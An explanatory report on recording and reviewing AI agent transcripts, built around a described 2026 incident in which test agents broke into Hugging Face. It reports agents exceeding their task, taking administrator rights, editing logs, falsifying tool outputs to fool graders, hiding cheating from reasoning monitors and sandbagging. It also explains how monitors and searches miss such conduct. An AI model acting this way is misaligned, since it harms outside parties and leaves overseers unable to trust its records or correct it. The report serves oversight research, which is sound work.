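# Recording and reading what AI agents do during sandboxed runs

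## What an agent's run leaves behind, and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. A chatbot answers a question with one piece of text, which the person who asked can read in full. An agent may issue hundreds of commands before it answers, and the person who set the task never sees most of what it writes along the way. AI laboratories and independent evaluators keep some or all of this material and use it to check whether a test worked, to find out why an agent failed and, increasingly, to look for behaviour that nobody asked for.

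In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack. The attack raised the urgent question of how much recording and reading what agents do can achieve, including whether someone would have noticed the trouble earlier if OpenAI had kept and read everything its agents produced.

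### Agents, runs and sandboxes

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The model operates the computer through a layer of software called the scaffold, which gives it the instructions, picks the commands out of its output, passes them on for execution and returns the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle of a run as a loop. The model writes some text, often beginning with reasoning, the text triggers a command, and the result or error message goes into the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. It can take anywhere from a handful of commands to thousands.

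An agent's intermediate output is everything it produces before its final answer. The chain of thought is its reasoning text, and a tool call is a command to a piece of software together with the result. The transcript is the ordered record of all this for one run, starting with the instructions. Anthropic's engineers also say "trace" or "trajectory", while *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates.

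Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems, because nobody can fully predict what commands a model will issue. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can call and whether it can execute code, host isolation stops it from escaping to the machine underneath, and network isolation controls what it can reach over a network, including the internet.

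A sandbox can be strict in one of these respects and open in another. In the July 2026 tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but AISI left internet access on so that agents could download the tools they needed. No agent broke out of the sandbox, but some used that access to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

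Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of the framework's documentation, the main evaluation process handles the tool call itself, and only the work that the call triggers, such as a shell command, runs inside the sandbox. Each command and result therefore passes through a program outside the sandbox, which is a sensible place to write the transcript.

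Evaluators sometimes switch off safeguards too. Commercial models usually run behind classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and outputs, and a test of hacking skill behind such a filter would partly measure the filter. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident says the company runs cybersecurity evaluations without the production classifiers to estimate the most a model can do. AISI, as a trusted tester, does the same. This is a sound reason, but it leaves the agent under fewer restraints than a customer's copy. Instructions and surrounding software can also make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI found in its own preliminary experiments that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in such a test could fall more than a hundredfold under the standing instructions and software of its public products. When these restraints are off,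 evaluators have to rely more on containment and monitoring.

### An invented transcript

The transcript below is made up. An agent in a sandbox without internet access receives an office-supplies budget and has to fill in the prices.

| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Fill in this year's prices for the 12 items in the spreadsheet, using the supplier's price list at the link. Report the total. |
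| 2 | Tool call and result | Command: open the spreadsheet. Result: 12 items, an empty price column, and a second sheet with last year's prices, total £1,240.00. |
| 3 | Tool call and result | Command: download the linked price list. Result: connection failed. |
| 4 | Reasoning (chain of thought) | The price list is not available. Last year's prices plus 3% would look about right. The checker probably only tests that the column is full and adds up. |
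| 5 | Tool call and result | Command: write last year's prices, times 1.03, into the price column. Result: 12 cells updated, total £1,277.20. |
| 6 | Final answer | The prices for all 12 items are now in the spreadsheet. The total is £1,277.20. |

The figures in the final answer are guesses, but a quick reader would not notice, because the column is full and the total matches the figures in it. The person who orders supplies on that budget will discover this later. The problem is easy to find in the transcript, which shows that the download failed in step 3 and that no later result contains a price from the supplier.

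Without step 4, a careful reader could still work out from step 5 that the agent had scaled up the old prices. But the reader would miss the remark about the checker, which makes the run look like reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend) rather than a clumsy shortcut.

Real agents meet tasks like this one. OpenAI reports that on 8 May 2026, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on several Google Drive links, although its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned at length, then tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server for software packages.

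*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classes unavailable tools and inaccessible information as contextual factors, separate from the agent's own errors in understanding or decision. In the invented run, the link that the evaluator supplied and the agent could not open is a contextual factor, while the agent's undisclosed guess is its own error. Someone who saw only the broken link would fix the task but not the agent's behaviour.

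### The transcript, the infrastructure log and the score

The spreadsheet run would leave two records besides the transcript. One is the infrastructure logs, which networks and servers write independently of the agent's software. These would show a failed or blocked connection and when it happened. The other is the evaluation's final score, which would probably be a pass if the grading program checks no more than the agent assumed it would.

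A score is easy to compare across thousands of runs. It can show whether the end result met the designers' written criterion, but very little about how the agent got there. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a successful bug fix may reflect understanding or a patch copied from the project's version history, and that a failure may come from a weak model or a faulty scaffold. Better grading would help with some of this, but not with another of their cases, in which an agent considers deceiving the evaluators in its reasoning and then answers honestly. The outcome is identical to that of an agent whose reasoning never mentioned deception.

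Infrastructure logs can show that something happened, when, and which machines were involved. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The alert didn't include a reason for the traffic, so staff had to review the agent's activity to learn that it had proposed a malicious code change to a public open-source project. Transcripts also have gaps, which network logs can fill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received transcripts from OpenAI with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so its investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened.

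The transcript is the richest of the three because it contains the agent's actions and, where the scaffold kept it, the reasoning before them. It is weaker evidence about the state of the world. In an example from Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing that the flight is booked, but one would have to check the airline's database to see whether a reservation exists. In the spreadsheet case, the network log might show whether the supplier's link was dead or the sandbox had blocked it, but the transcript would not. Even the agent's instructions can be hard to recover because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, they come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model. This is presumably why Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have documentation of the system and information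 about its tools as well as activity logs.

### Four conditions for a record to help

For a record to give warning of a problem, four conditions have to hold.

1. **Recording.** Some system records the behaviour, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
2. **Reading.** Somebody, or some program, reads that part of the record.
3. **Recognition.** The reader recognises the behaviour as a problem.
4. **Action.** Someone with the authority to intervene does so, in time to matter.

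The conditions multiply. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have held, then

P(warning that leads to action) = P(recording) × P(reading) × P(recognition) × P(action).

Suppose, for illustration, that recording, reading, recognition and action each have a 90% chance of success. The record then leads to action in about 66% of cases. If recording, recognition and action were certain but readers reached only one problematic transcript in twenty, the figure would be 5%. Keeping every intermediate output cannot be enough by itself, because it improves only recording.

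The spreadsheet run could fail at any of the four. For example, the scaffold might discard the chain of thought, or the run might pass, so nobody opens the transcript. Many organisations now have an automated monitor, usually another language model, read transcripts and flag some of them.

Faults are hard to recognize because the same action can be wrong in one context and helpful in another. Step 5 would have been reasonable help if the agent had stated in its final answer that the prices were estimates. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. OpenAI acknowledges that developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from faults during training.

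The fourth condition depends on escalation, which means passing a flag to people who can stop a run. Even a perfectly accurate monitor won't get a run stopped if nobody with that authority reads its flags. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals before the Hugging Face attack could have triggered an earlier response.

### When to read, and how much

Live monitoring means reading a run while it is in progress, so that someone can stop it. Retrospective review means reading stored transcripts after the runs end. Dubois and colleagues note that automated scanners can work in either mode, so the two differ mostly in timing and in what a reader can still change.

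A live monitor on the spreadsheet run would have had access to steps 1 to 4 before the agent wrote any prices, and could have blocked step 5. But it would have had to judge the run from an incomplete record. At step 4 the agent could still have disclosed its estimate, and the omission did not occur until the final answer. Someone reading the record after the run has all of it, can compare it with other runs, and can return to it months later with a better question, but is too late to prevent anything the agent did to outside systems.

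AISI's July incident gives some idea of why the delay matters. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring picked up the traffic afterwards. AISI judges that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Once the alert came, staff stopped every run within an hour. Retrospective review can still be useful because evaluators launch runs in batches, and someone who reads a transcript an hour after its run has ended may be able to warn them about the runs that follow.

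Teams also choose how much to read. Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts, and the company does not take a test score at face value until someone has read some of them. However, its guide also lists manual review among the methods that do not scale. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They delegated most of the reading to analysis agents, which are AI agents that search and summarise other agents' transcripts for a human investigator.

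The usual alternative is to read a sample. Random sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. AISI reviewed all 122 runs in its July evaluation and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. If its staff had read ten transcripts at random, they would have had about a 59% chance of finding at least one of those 10 runs, and about an 8% chance of finding a particular one, such as the run with the malicious code change. Both figures assume that the reader would have recognised the problem in the transcript.

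Targeted sampling can improve on this. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs with tool errors, runs close to their limits, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The spreadsheet run would be in the first group, because its download failed. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. That would miss the problem in the spreadsheet run, because steps 1 and 6 are consistent with each other.

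Storing everything and reading everything are separate decisions. An organisation has to decide what to store before the run, because nobody can recover reasoning text that the software has discarded. It can postpone the reading, repeat it, or limit it to part of the material. Storage raises concerns about space, confidentiality and personal data, while the objection to reading is that it takes staff time and computing power. Ezell and colleagues similarly separate their recommendations for what an incident report should include from those for what developers should retain and give to investigators on request.

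Records are worth keeping even if nobody has read them yet. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went back to the chains of thought from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. The finding came too late to prevent the attack, but OpenAI could not have made it this way without the stored reasoning.

Which runs are worth reading also depends on the question. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether a cybersecurity test had measured what it was supposed to, and they left incomplete runs out of their working database. An investigator who suspected misconduct would want those runs, because the misconduct may have happened in a run that crashed or that somebody cut short. The investigator could still look for them in the larger archive from which Dubois and colleagues drew their selection.

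## How far the record can be trusted

A stored transcript is useful only as far as it is complete and true. It can preserve the exact text of an agent's commands, but the results come from a sandbox that the agent partly controls. The reasoning text may also be incomplete, because a model can act on considerations it never writes down. The attack on Hugging Face provides unusually good evidence on both points, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing and some tried to falsify their transcripts.

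### Inside or outside the container

An agent usually works in a container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. An agent with enough permissions can edit the log of its own actions if the logging program stores that log in the same container. If the log is stored elsewhere, the agent has to break out of the container before it can change existing entries.

METR reports that agents in OpenAI's July tests commonly edited the log files inside the containers. The edits did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a different mechanism had recorded them. The agents usually understood this. One concluded that it could delete the log it had access to, but that the grader probably used another log that it could not modify.

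Keeping the log outside the container protects existing entries but does not ensure that new ones are true. The model's own text, including its commands, can go straight into the transcript, but the results of those commands come from a program inside the sandbox. An agent that has taken over that program can return false results, and the logging program will store them like any others.

If the agent in the invented spreadsheet run had done this at step 3, the transcript would show a successful download and a price list that the supplier never sent. A reader would have no reason to doubt the total. Only the network log would show the failed connection.

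The record can also be trusted only if agents cannot get into the logging system. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines in its research environment. METR, which investigated events up to 13 July, found no case of an agent changing a transcript after it was recorded, but it does not rule one out. It had no transcripts from the days when the agents had the most access.

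### Gaps in the OpenAI transcripts

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked with about 1,300 transcripts. Most came from a text search for agents that had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents ran the board on an internal server meant for installing software packages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redactions.

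Most of the transcripts were still missing a little of the agent's activity. One cause was container resets, which returned a container to an earlier state and removed recent entries from both the transcript and the agent's memory. Notes on the message board survived the resets, and from these METR estimates that resets erased about 3–4% of the record of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Other transcripts stopped while their agents were still working, and METR does not know how many did or why.

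To measure the overall loss, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and had analysis agents search every transcript for the action that had written each message. The search found the action for 93 of them. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended too early or a reset had removed that stretch. One message had no identifiable author. METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the relevant week, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval around 93 hits runs from about 86% to 97%.

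This is a good test, but it only covers activity that reached the board. Actions that produced no message could be missing at a different rate, and an agent that kept away from the board would not be in the collection at all. A gap of less than 10% barely changes an estimate of how common a behaviour was, but it could easily contain the only instance of a rare one. Some of the gaps are also at the ends of runs, when agents submit their answers. METR did not carefully study how agents ultimately tried to cheat when they submitted, and it thinks the missing endings partly explain why its searches found so little of this.

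The lack of times for single actions was easier to repair. The investigators found moments when an agent saw the time, for instance because it had asked the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test this method, they hid known readings and predicted them from the others. The median error across about 139,000 such trials was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. But clock readings tend to cluster, so the test is weak for long stretches without any. The readings are also tool results, the part of the transcript that some of these agents had learned to falsify. As an outside check, OpenAI supplied true times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

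Small timing errors can still change the account of what happened. Three agents seem to have falsified tool calls a little before the agent whose method spread through the board. METR does not know why the other agents ignored these earlier successes. The reconstructed times may be wrong, and the three may not have been earlier at all.

Agents also communicated outside the message board. They left notes in other parts of the package server, and some passed files through an external service or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server. METR's understanding is consistent with this, though it did not investigate the figure carefully. Its own scans suggest that the remaining channels carried a small minority of the relevant traffic. A transcript may show an agent fetching a file without showing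 who put it there or why.

The copy of the board may have been altered, though METR considers this unlikely. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, when agents already had administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package server. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed.

### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contain clear evidence of falsified tool calls. In these calls, the transcript shows an ordinary command, but some or all of the output is invented. In the more advanced cases, the computer ran a different command from the one recorded. Agents shared methods for doing this on the message board, and others tried them.

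All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word is followed by a different word that the agent had chosen as a marker. METR looked for agents that had falsified many calls, or had falsified calls subtly to achieve something, and found none. The transcript also recorded the actions an agent took to set up the falsification, and the technique did not let the agent see any output that was missing from the transcript. A reader who saves time by looking only at the last part of the run will therefore miss the setup and not know to distrust what follows it.

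The count of 96 is a minimum. METR's earlier search for general deception did not pick up the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found the 96 but missed several others that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Much of the falsification was complex and happened in background processes, which the model doing the search had trouble following.

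METR accepts that sufficiently ambitious tampering might be undetectable from the transcript alone. It argues that this is unlikely to have happened because crude tests are far from flawless concealment, so one would expect to see some attempts in between, and it saw none. This argument is fairly convincing for the July agents, who developed their methods in front of one another and left most of the process in the collection. It would be much less convincing for an agent that started with a working method.

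The 7% figure cannot be applied to agents in general, because the collection consists largely of agents that used the board where the tools were circulating. These agents also had an unusual motive, which was to deceive an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such grader in this test. In its searches, METR found frequent reasoning about how to evade automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people.

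That is reassuring about these particular agents, but less so about using AI models to read transcripts, because agents elsewhere may come to believe the same thing and be right. The more an organisation relies on automated readers, the more an agent can gain from a transcript that looks clean.

### Whether METR and OpenAI contradict each other

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool trajectories "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR writes that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts it reviewed. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the agreed scope. Neither report explains why the two accounts differ.

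The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed the log itself. METR searched the real transcripts for agents rewriting or deleting earlier entries and found none that succeeded. On this reading, the logging system worked as intended, and it recorded some false results in those 96 transcripts. OpenAI probably meant this, although its sentence does not make it clear.

If the sentence means that the logs correctly show what the agents ran, METR's findings contradict it. The conflict could be resolved if OpenAI's monitors read a different and more reliable record from the one METR received, but OpenAI does not describe such a record, and METR guesses that a grader checking transcripts would have used transcripts like those it had. The falsifications may never have changed a score, but that would tell us little about the logs, because the grading program in this test did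 not read transcripts.

OpenAI's statement is therefore a reason to believe that nobody tampered with the archive, but it doesn't show that every tool result in it is accurate. To check an important result, an investigator needs a second record from a source the agent does not control. OpenAI plans to add sensors to the machines that host the containers, and to set a common baseline of monitoring for networks, access rights and the systems that manage the machines. Investigators could use these to compare what the sandbox reported with what the machine did, as long as agents cannot reach the sensors too.

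### What reasoning can show

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions does not show why it took them. Many agents in the July attack downloaded private datasets from Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR had an analysis agent read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It detected interest in the grading program in 97 of them, and interest in solutions or records of other runs in 89. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose understanding the grader for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives are hard to separate.

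Reasoning also shows what an agent knew. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and then carried on. Someone who saw only the commands might have concluded that the agents had misunderstood their instructions, and might have tried to fix the problem by writing clearer ones. Stated intentions still need to be read with care. In the same transcripts, some agents asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely limited what they did.

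The text may also leave out the true cause of what an agent did. A language model generates its reasoning one token at a time, and the transcript records the tokens but not the calculations that selected them. A model can settle on an answer without writing down what led to it, and then write a plausible justification. The usual training rewards good results whether or not the model accurately describes how it reached them.

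Researchers therefore distinguish between faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the behaviour, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that worries them. The agent in the spreadsheet run might have had some unstated reason for choosing 3%, which would make its reasoning unfaithful on that point, but a reader could still tell from the text that the prices were guesses, which is often enough for oversight.

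There is also reason to trust the written reasoning more on difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model working on a sufficiently hard problem has to write down intermediate steps, because it cannot do all the work before producing the next token. On easier tasks it may not need to write them down, and its tendency to do so can change.

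### The measurements of 2025

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The reasoning model had found ways to pass the tests without writing a working program. GPT-4o caught about 95% of these cases when it was given the model's reasoning, compared with about 60% when it was given only the model's actions.

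The researchers then tried penalizing the model whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. To see why, suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time and cheating always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and reasoning that mentions cheating loses 1 point. Honest attempts then average 0.3 points, cheating openly scores 0, and cheating without mentioning it scores 1.

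| Behaviour | Average points for passing | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than open cheating, but silent cheating scores higher than either. Training will therefore reinforce silent cheating if the model ever tries it. The developer is then worse off than before, because the model still cheats and the monitor no longer detects it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to the reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on the particular models in the experiment, which are long out of date.

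*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how much reasoning leaves out without any such pressure. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

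The difference between these numbers and the 95% that Baker and colleagues found probably comes mostly from the tasks. Following a hint takes no work, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. Tampering with software tests takes several steps and leaves traces in the model's actions, which the monitor in the OpenAI experiment could also read. The attack on Hugging Face lasted days and was much more like the programming tasks.

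A monitor's recall, the share of misbehaving runs it flags, matters a great deal when it finds nothing. Suppose 5% of runs contain misbehaviour and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If its recall is 95%, a run that it passes has about a 0.3% chance of containing misbehaviour. If its recall is 25%, the chance is still about 3.8%, so the pass should hardly change what one believes about the run. An admission of misbehaviour in the agent's reasoning is informative in either case.

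*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations to study the subject more systematically. Some change a detail of the task, observe whether the model's behaviour changes with it, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the detail mattered. Others test whether a monitor can identify the approach a model took, or recognise a property of the result, such as a cheat. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, longer reasoning generally helped, and reading the reasoning worked better than reading actions alone. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time.

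### The openness of the July agents

The agents in the July attack fit this fairly optimistic picture. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the grader. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its collection expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but when it searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning, it found none. The agents worked hard to falsify their actions and wrote that they were doing so, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too.

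METR is not sure why the models were open in their reasoning. One agent seemed to think that its thoughts might not be in the log. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text, so the models never had a reason to worry about who reads it. If so, their openness is a by-product of a training policy and could disappear if the policy changed or if the reasoning came under pressure in some other way.

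OpenAI's response to the incident suggests how that might happen unintentionally. The company plans to discourage misaligned behaviour by making wider use of reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training. Its report does not specify whether these will read the reasoning. If they do, the experiment of March 2025 applies directly. If they score only actions and answers, there may still be a weaker effect, because the same network writes the answers and the reasoning.

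Monitoring may also lead later models to expect that their reasoning will be read. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of reasoning to training, evaluations and internal coding work, and an agent that assumed today that nobody was reading its reasoning would often be wrong.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The first major warning came with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, within two months of the July attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks.

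The monitorability tests measure what information a monitor needs to catch the model in various situations. OpenAI ran them under ordinary conditions and under conditions that gave the model an incentive to evade, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that quotes the system card. Controllability is a separate measure of how well a model can shape its own reasoning text when it tries. The news site Forkast puts it at 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A high value means that the model could hide something more easily, which removes one reason to trust what it writes, but it does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

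OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It has also found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests to OpenAI that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Both points have some force, but they do not explain the whole decline in monitorability, because the system card also reports decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the card describes monitorability as significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's across most output lengths, so the problem does not seem limited to short outputs.

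OpenAI also argues that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much of this drop reflects better behaviour. If the flags came from a monitor that uses the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less will receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 90% of the older model's misbehaviour and raises 90 flags, which implies 100 cases. If the newer model receives 45 flags, that implies 50 cases if the monitor still catches 90%, but 75 if it catches only 60%. Misbehaviour would then have fallen by 25% rather than 50%.

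OpenAI made its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) more cautious on this subject in a revision of 9 September. The revision added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with the limits of monitoring. It also stressed that one measure, which counts how often a model thinks about how it will be graded or monitored, includes only cases where the model puts the thought into words. A model that had the thought without writing it down would score better.

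The reasons for the decline are not fully clear. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which the network passes its internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next token, so it can do more work for each word that reaches the transcript. Forkast links the less legible reasoning to this design. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) did not necessarily blame the design for making Astra itself harder to monitor. They worried more about the precedent, because other companies could adopt the technique, take it further and end up with models whose reasoning steps no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.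 Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called the monitoring of models' reasoning "fragile".

### One layer among several

More broadly, OpenAI replies that it does not depend on reading the model's chain of thought. Its safety overview describes alignment (training the model to behave well) as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional one. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, and says the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

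This is a reasonable position. A monitor that gets less from the reasoning can still use the commands and their results. The March 2025 experiment suggests that these are quite useful, since the monitor without reasoning caught about 60% of the cheating. But it missed about 40%, compared with 5% for the monitor with reasoning. Whether other layers can make up the difference depends on whether they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same cases.

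The July transcripts suggest that failures in the two parts of the record could well occur together. In the falsified tool calls that METR quotes, the agents announce the test in their reasoning, describe it and celebrate when it works. This makes otherwise puzzling output easy to explain. An agent with better control over its reasoning could run the same test without mentioning it there. The transcript would still include the preparation, but only as a series of technical commands of the kind that METR's search model already had trouble following.

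## How large sets of transcripts are searched

A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to finish a transcript of a million tokens. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, many of them far longer than a million tokens. They could read only a tiny fraction themselves, so their findings depended heavily on how they searched the rest.

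Evaluators usually search in stages. They choose which runs to include, filter them with text patterns, have a language model classify what remains, send analysis agents to investigate the results, and then read a few passages themselves.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The archive of runs | A collection to search | Relevant runs without the chosen signs |
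| Text patterns | The collection and a list of words or patterns | Every exact match | The same behaviour in other words |
| Model classifier | Transcripts, or pieces of them, and a written definition | Labels, ratings and cited passages | Behaviour outside the definition, or too technical for the model to follow |
| Analysis agents | Labels, transcripts and a broad question | A written account with examples | Whatever the agents overlook, misread or leave out |
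| Human reading | A short list of passages | A judgement | Everything that the earlier stages dropped |

Later stages of a search cannot find activity that earlier stages left out. If the chosen runs contain 30% of the relevant activity, even a perfect classifier will find only that 30%.

### Choosing the runs

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked. It had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, the vulnerabilities the agents used, or a hacked cloud sandbox they used as a staging ground. Transcripts selected this way are useful for working out how the break-in happened, but much less useful for finding out how many agents took part or what the agents were doing the rest of the time.

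METR measured what was missing by tracing a random sample of messages from the agents' board back to the transcripts, as it later did with the full collection. If the collection contains a share c of the writing, and the search finds a share s of the actions that are there, then on average

share of messages traced = c × s.

An imperfect search therefore makes the collection look less complete than it is.

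METR drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of the 15 to an author in the first set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the search alone raised the share traced from 20% to 40%. Fifteen messages are also too few for a precise estimate, since the usual 95% confidence interval for six of 15 is about 16% to 68%.

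OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. This narrowed the interval to about 20% to 30%. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%, which would be right if its search had missed about one in six matching actions.

METR had warned in its draft report that the investigators could be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected this set by a simpler rule, searching the two models' runs from 7 to 13 July for the path of the main message board followed by "zz". Agents began their messages with these letters, and their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the messages appeared first. The same pattern had been among the signs used to select the first set, so OpenAI must have taken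 only some of the matches then, or required other signs as well.

The two sets together contained a bit over 90% of the board's activity. That figure counts all messages, so it is not strictly comparable with the 25–30%, which counts only messages about the attack. But OpenAI had chosen the first set for signs of the attack, so its share of all messages was probably even lower.

The larger set changed the findings considerably. METR first learned from this set that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. After the second visit, METR had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, it could see who had written and read each message, and so work out how the agents' joint projects had developed.

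This test gives more weight to agents that posted more messages. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, so it counts hundreds of times as much as an agent that posted once. A collection could therefore score well while missing many of the agents that posted little. Most investigators won't have a message board to sample from, but they could probably use network logs in the same way, by drawing connections at random and looking for the commands that opened them.

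Some studies avoid the problem by including every run. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, used all 6,390 runs from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Even a complete set of test runs is the wrong material for questions about ordinary use, so *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) searched 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, where agents have less reason to suspect they are being tested.

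### Searching for words

Searching for text patterns is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same answer every time. It works well for messages that software always words the same way, such as "command not found". In the invented spreadsheet run, a search for "connection failed" would find step 3, but a search for "cheat" or "hack" would find nothing, even though a person reading step 4 would see the problem immediately.

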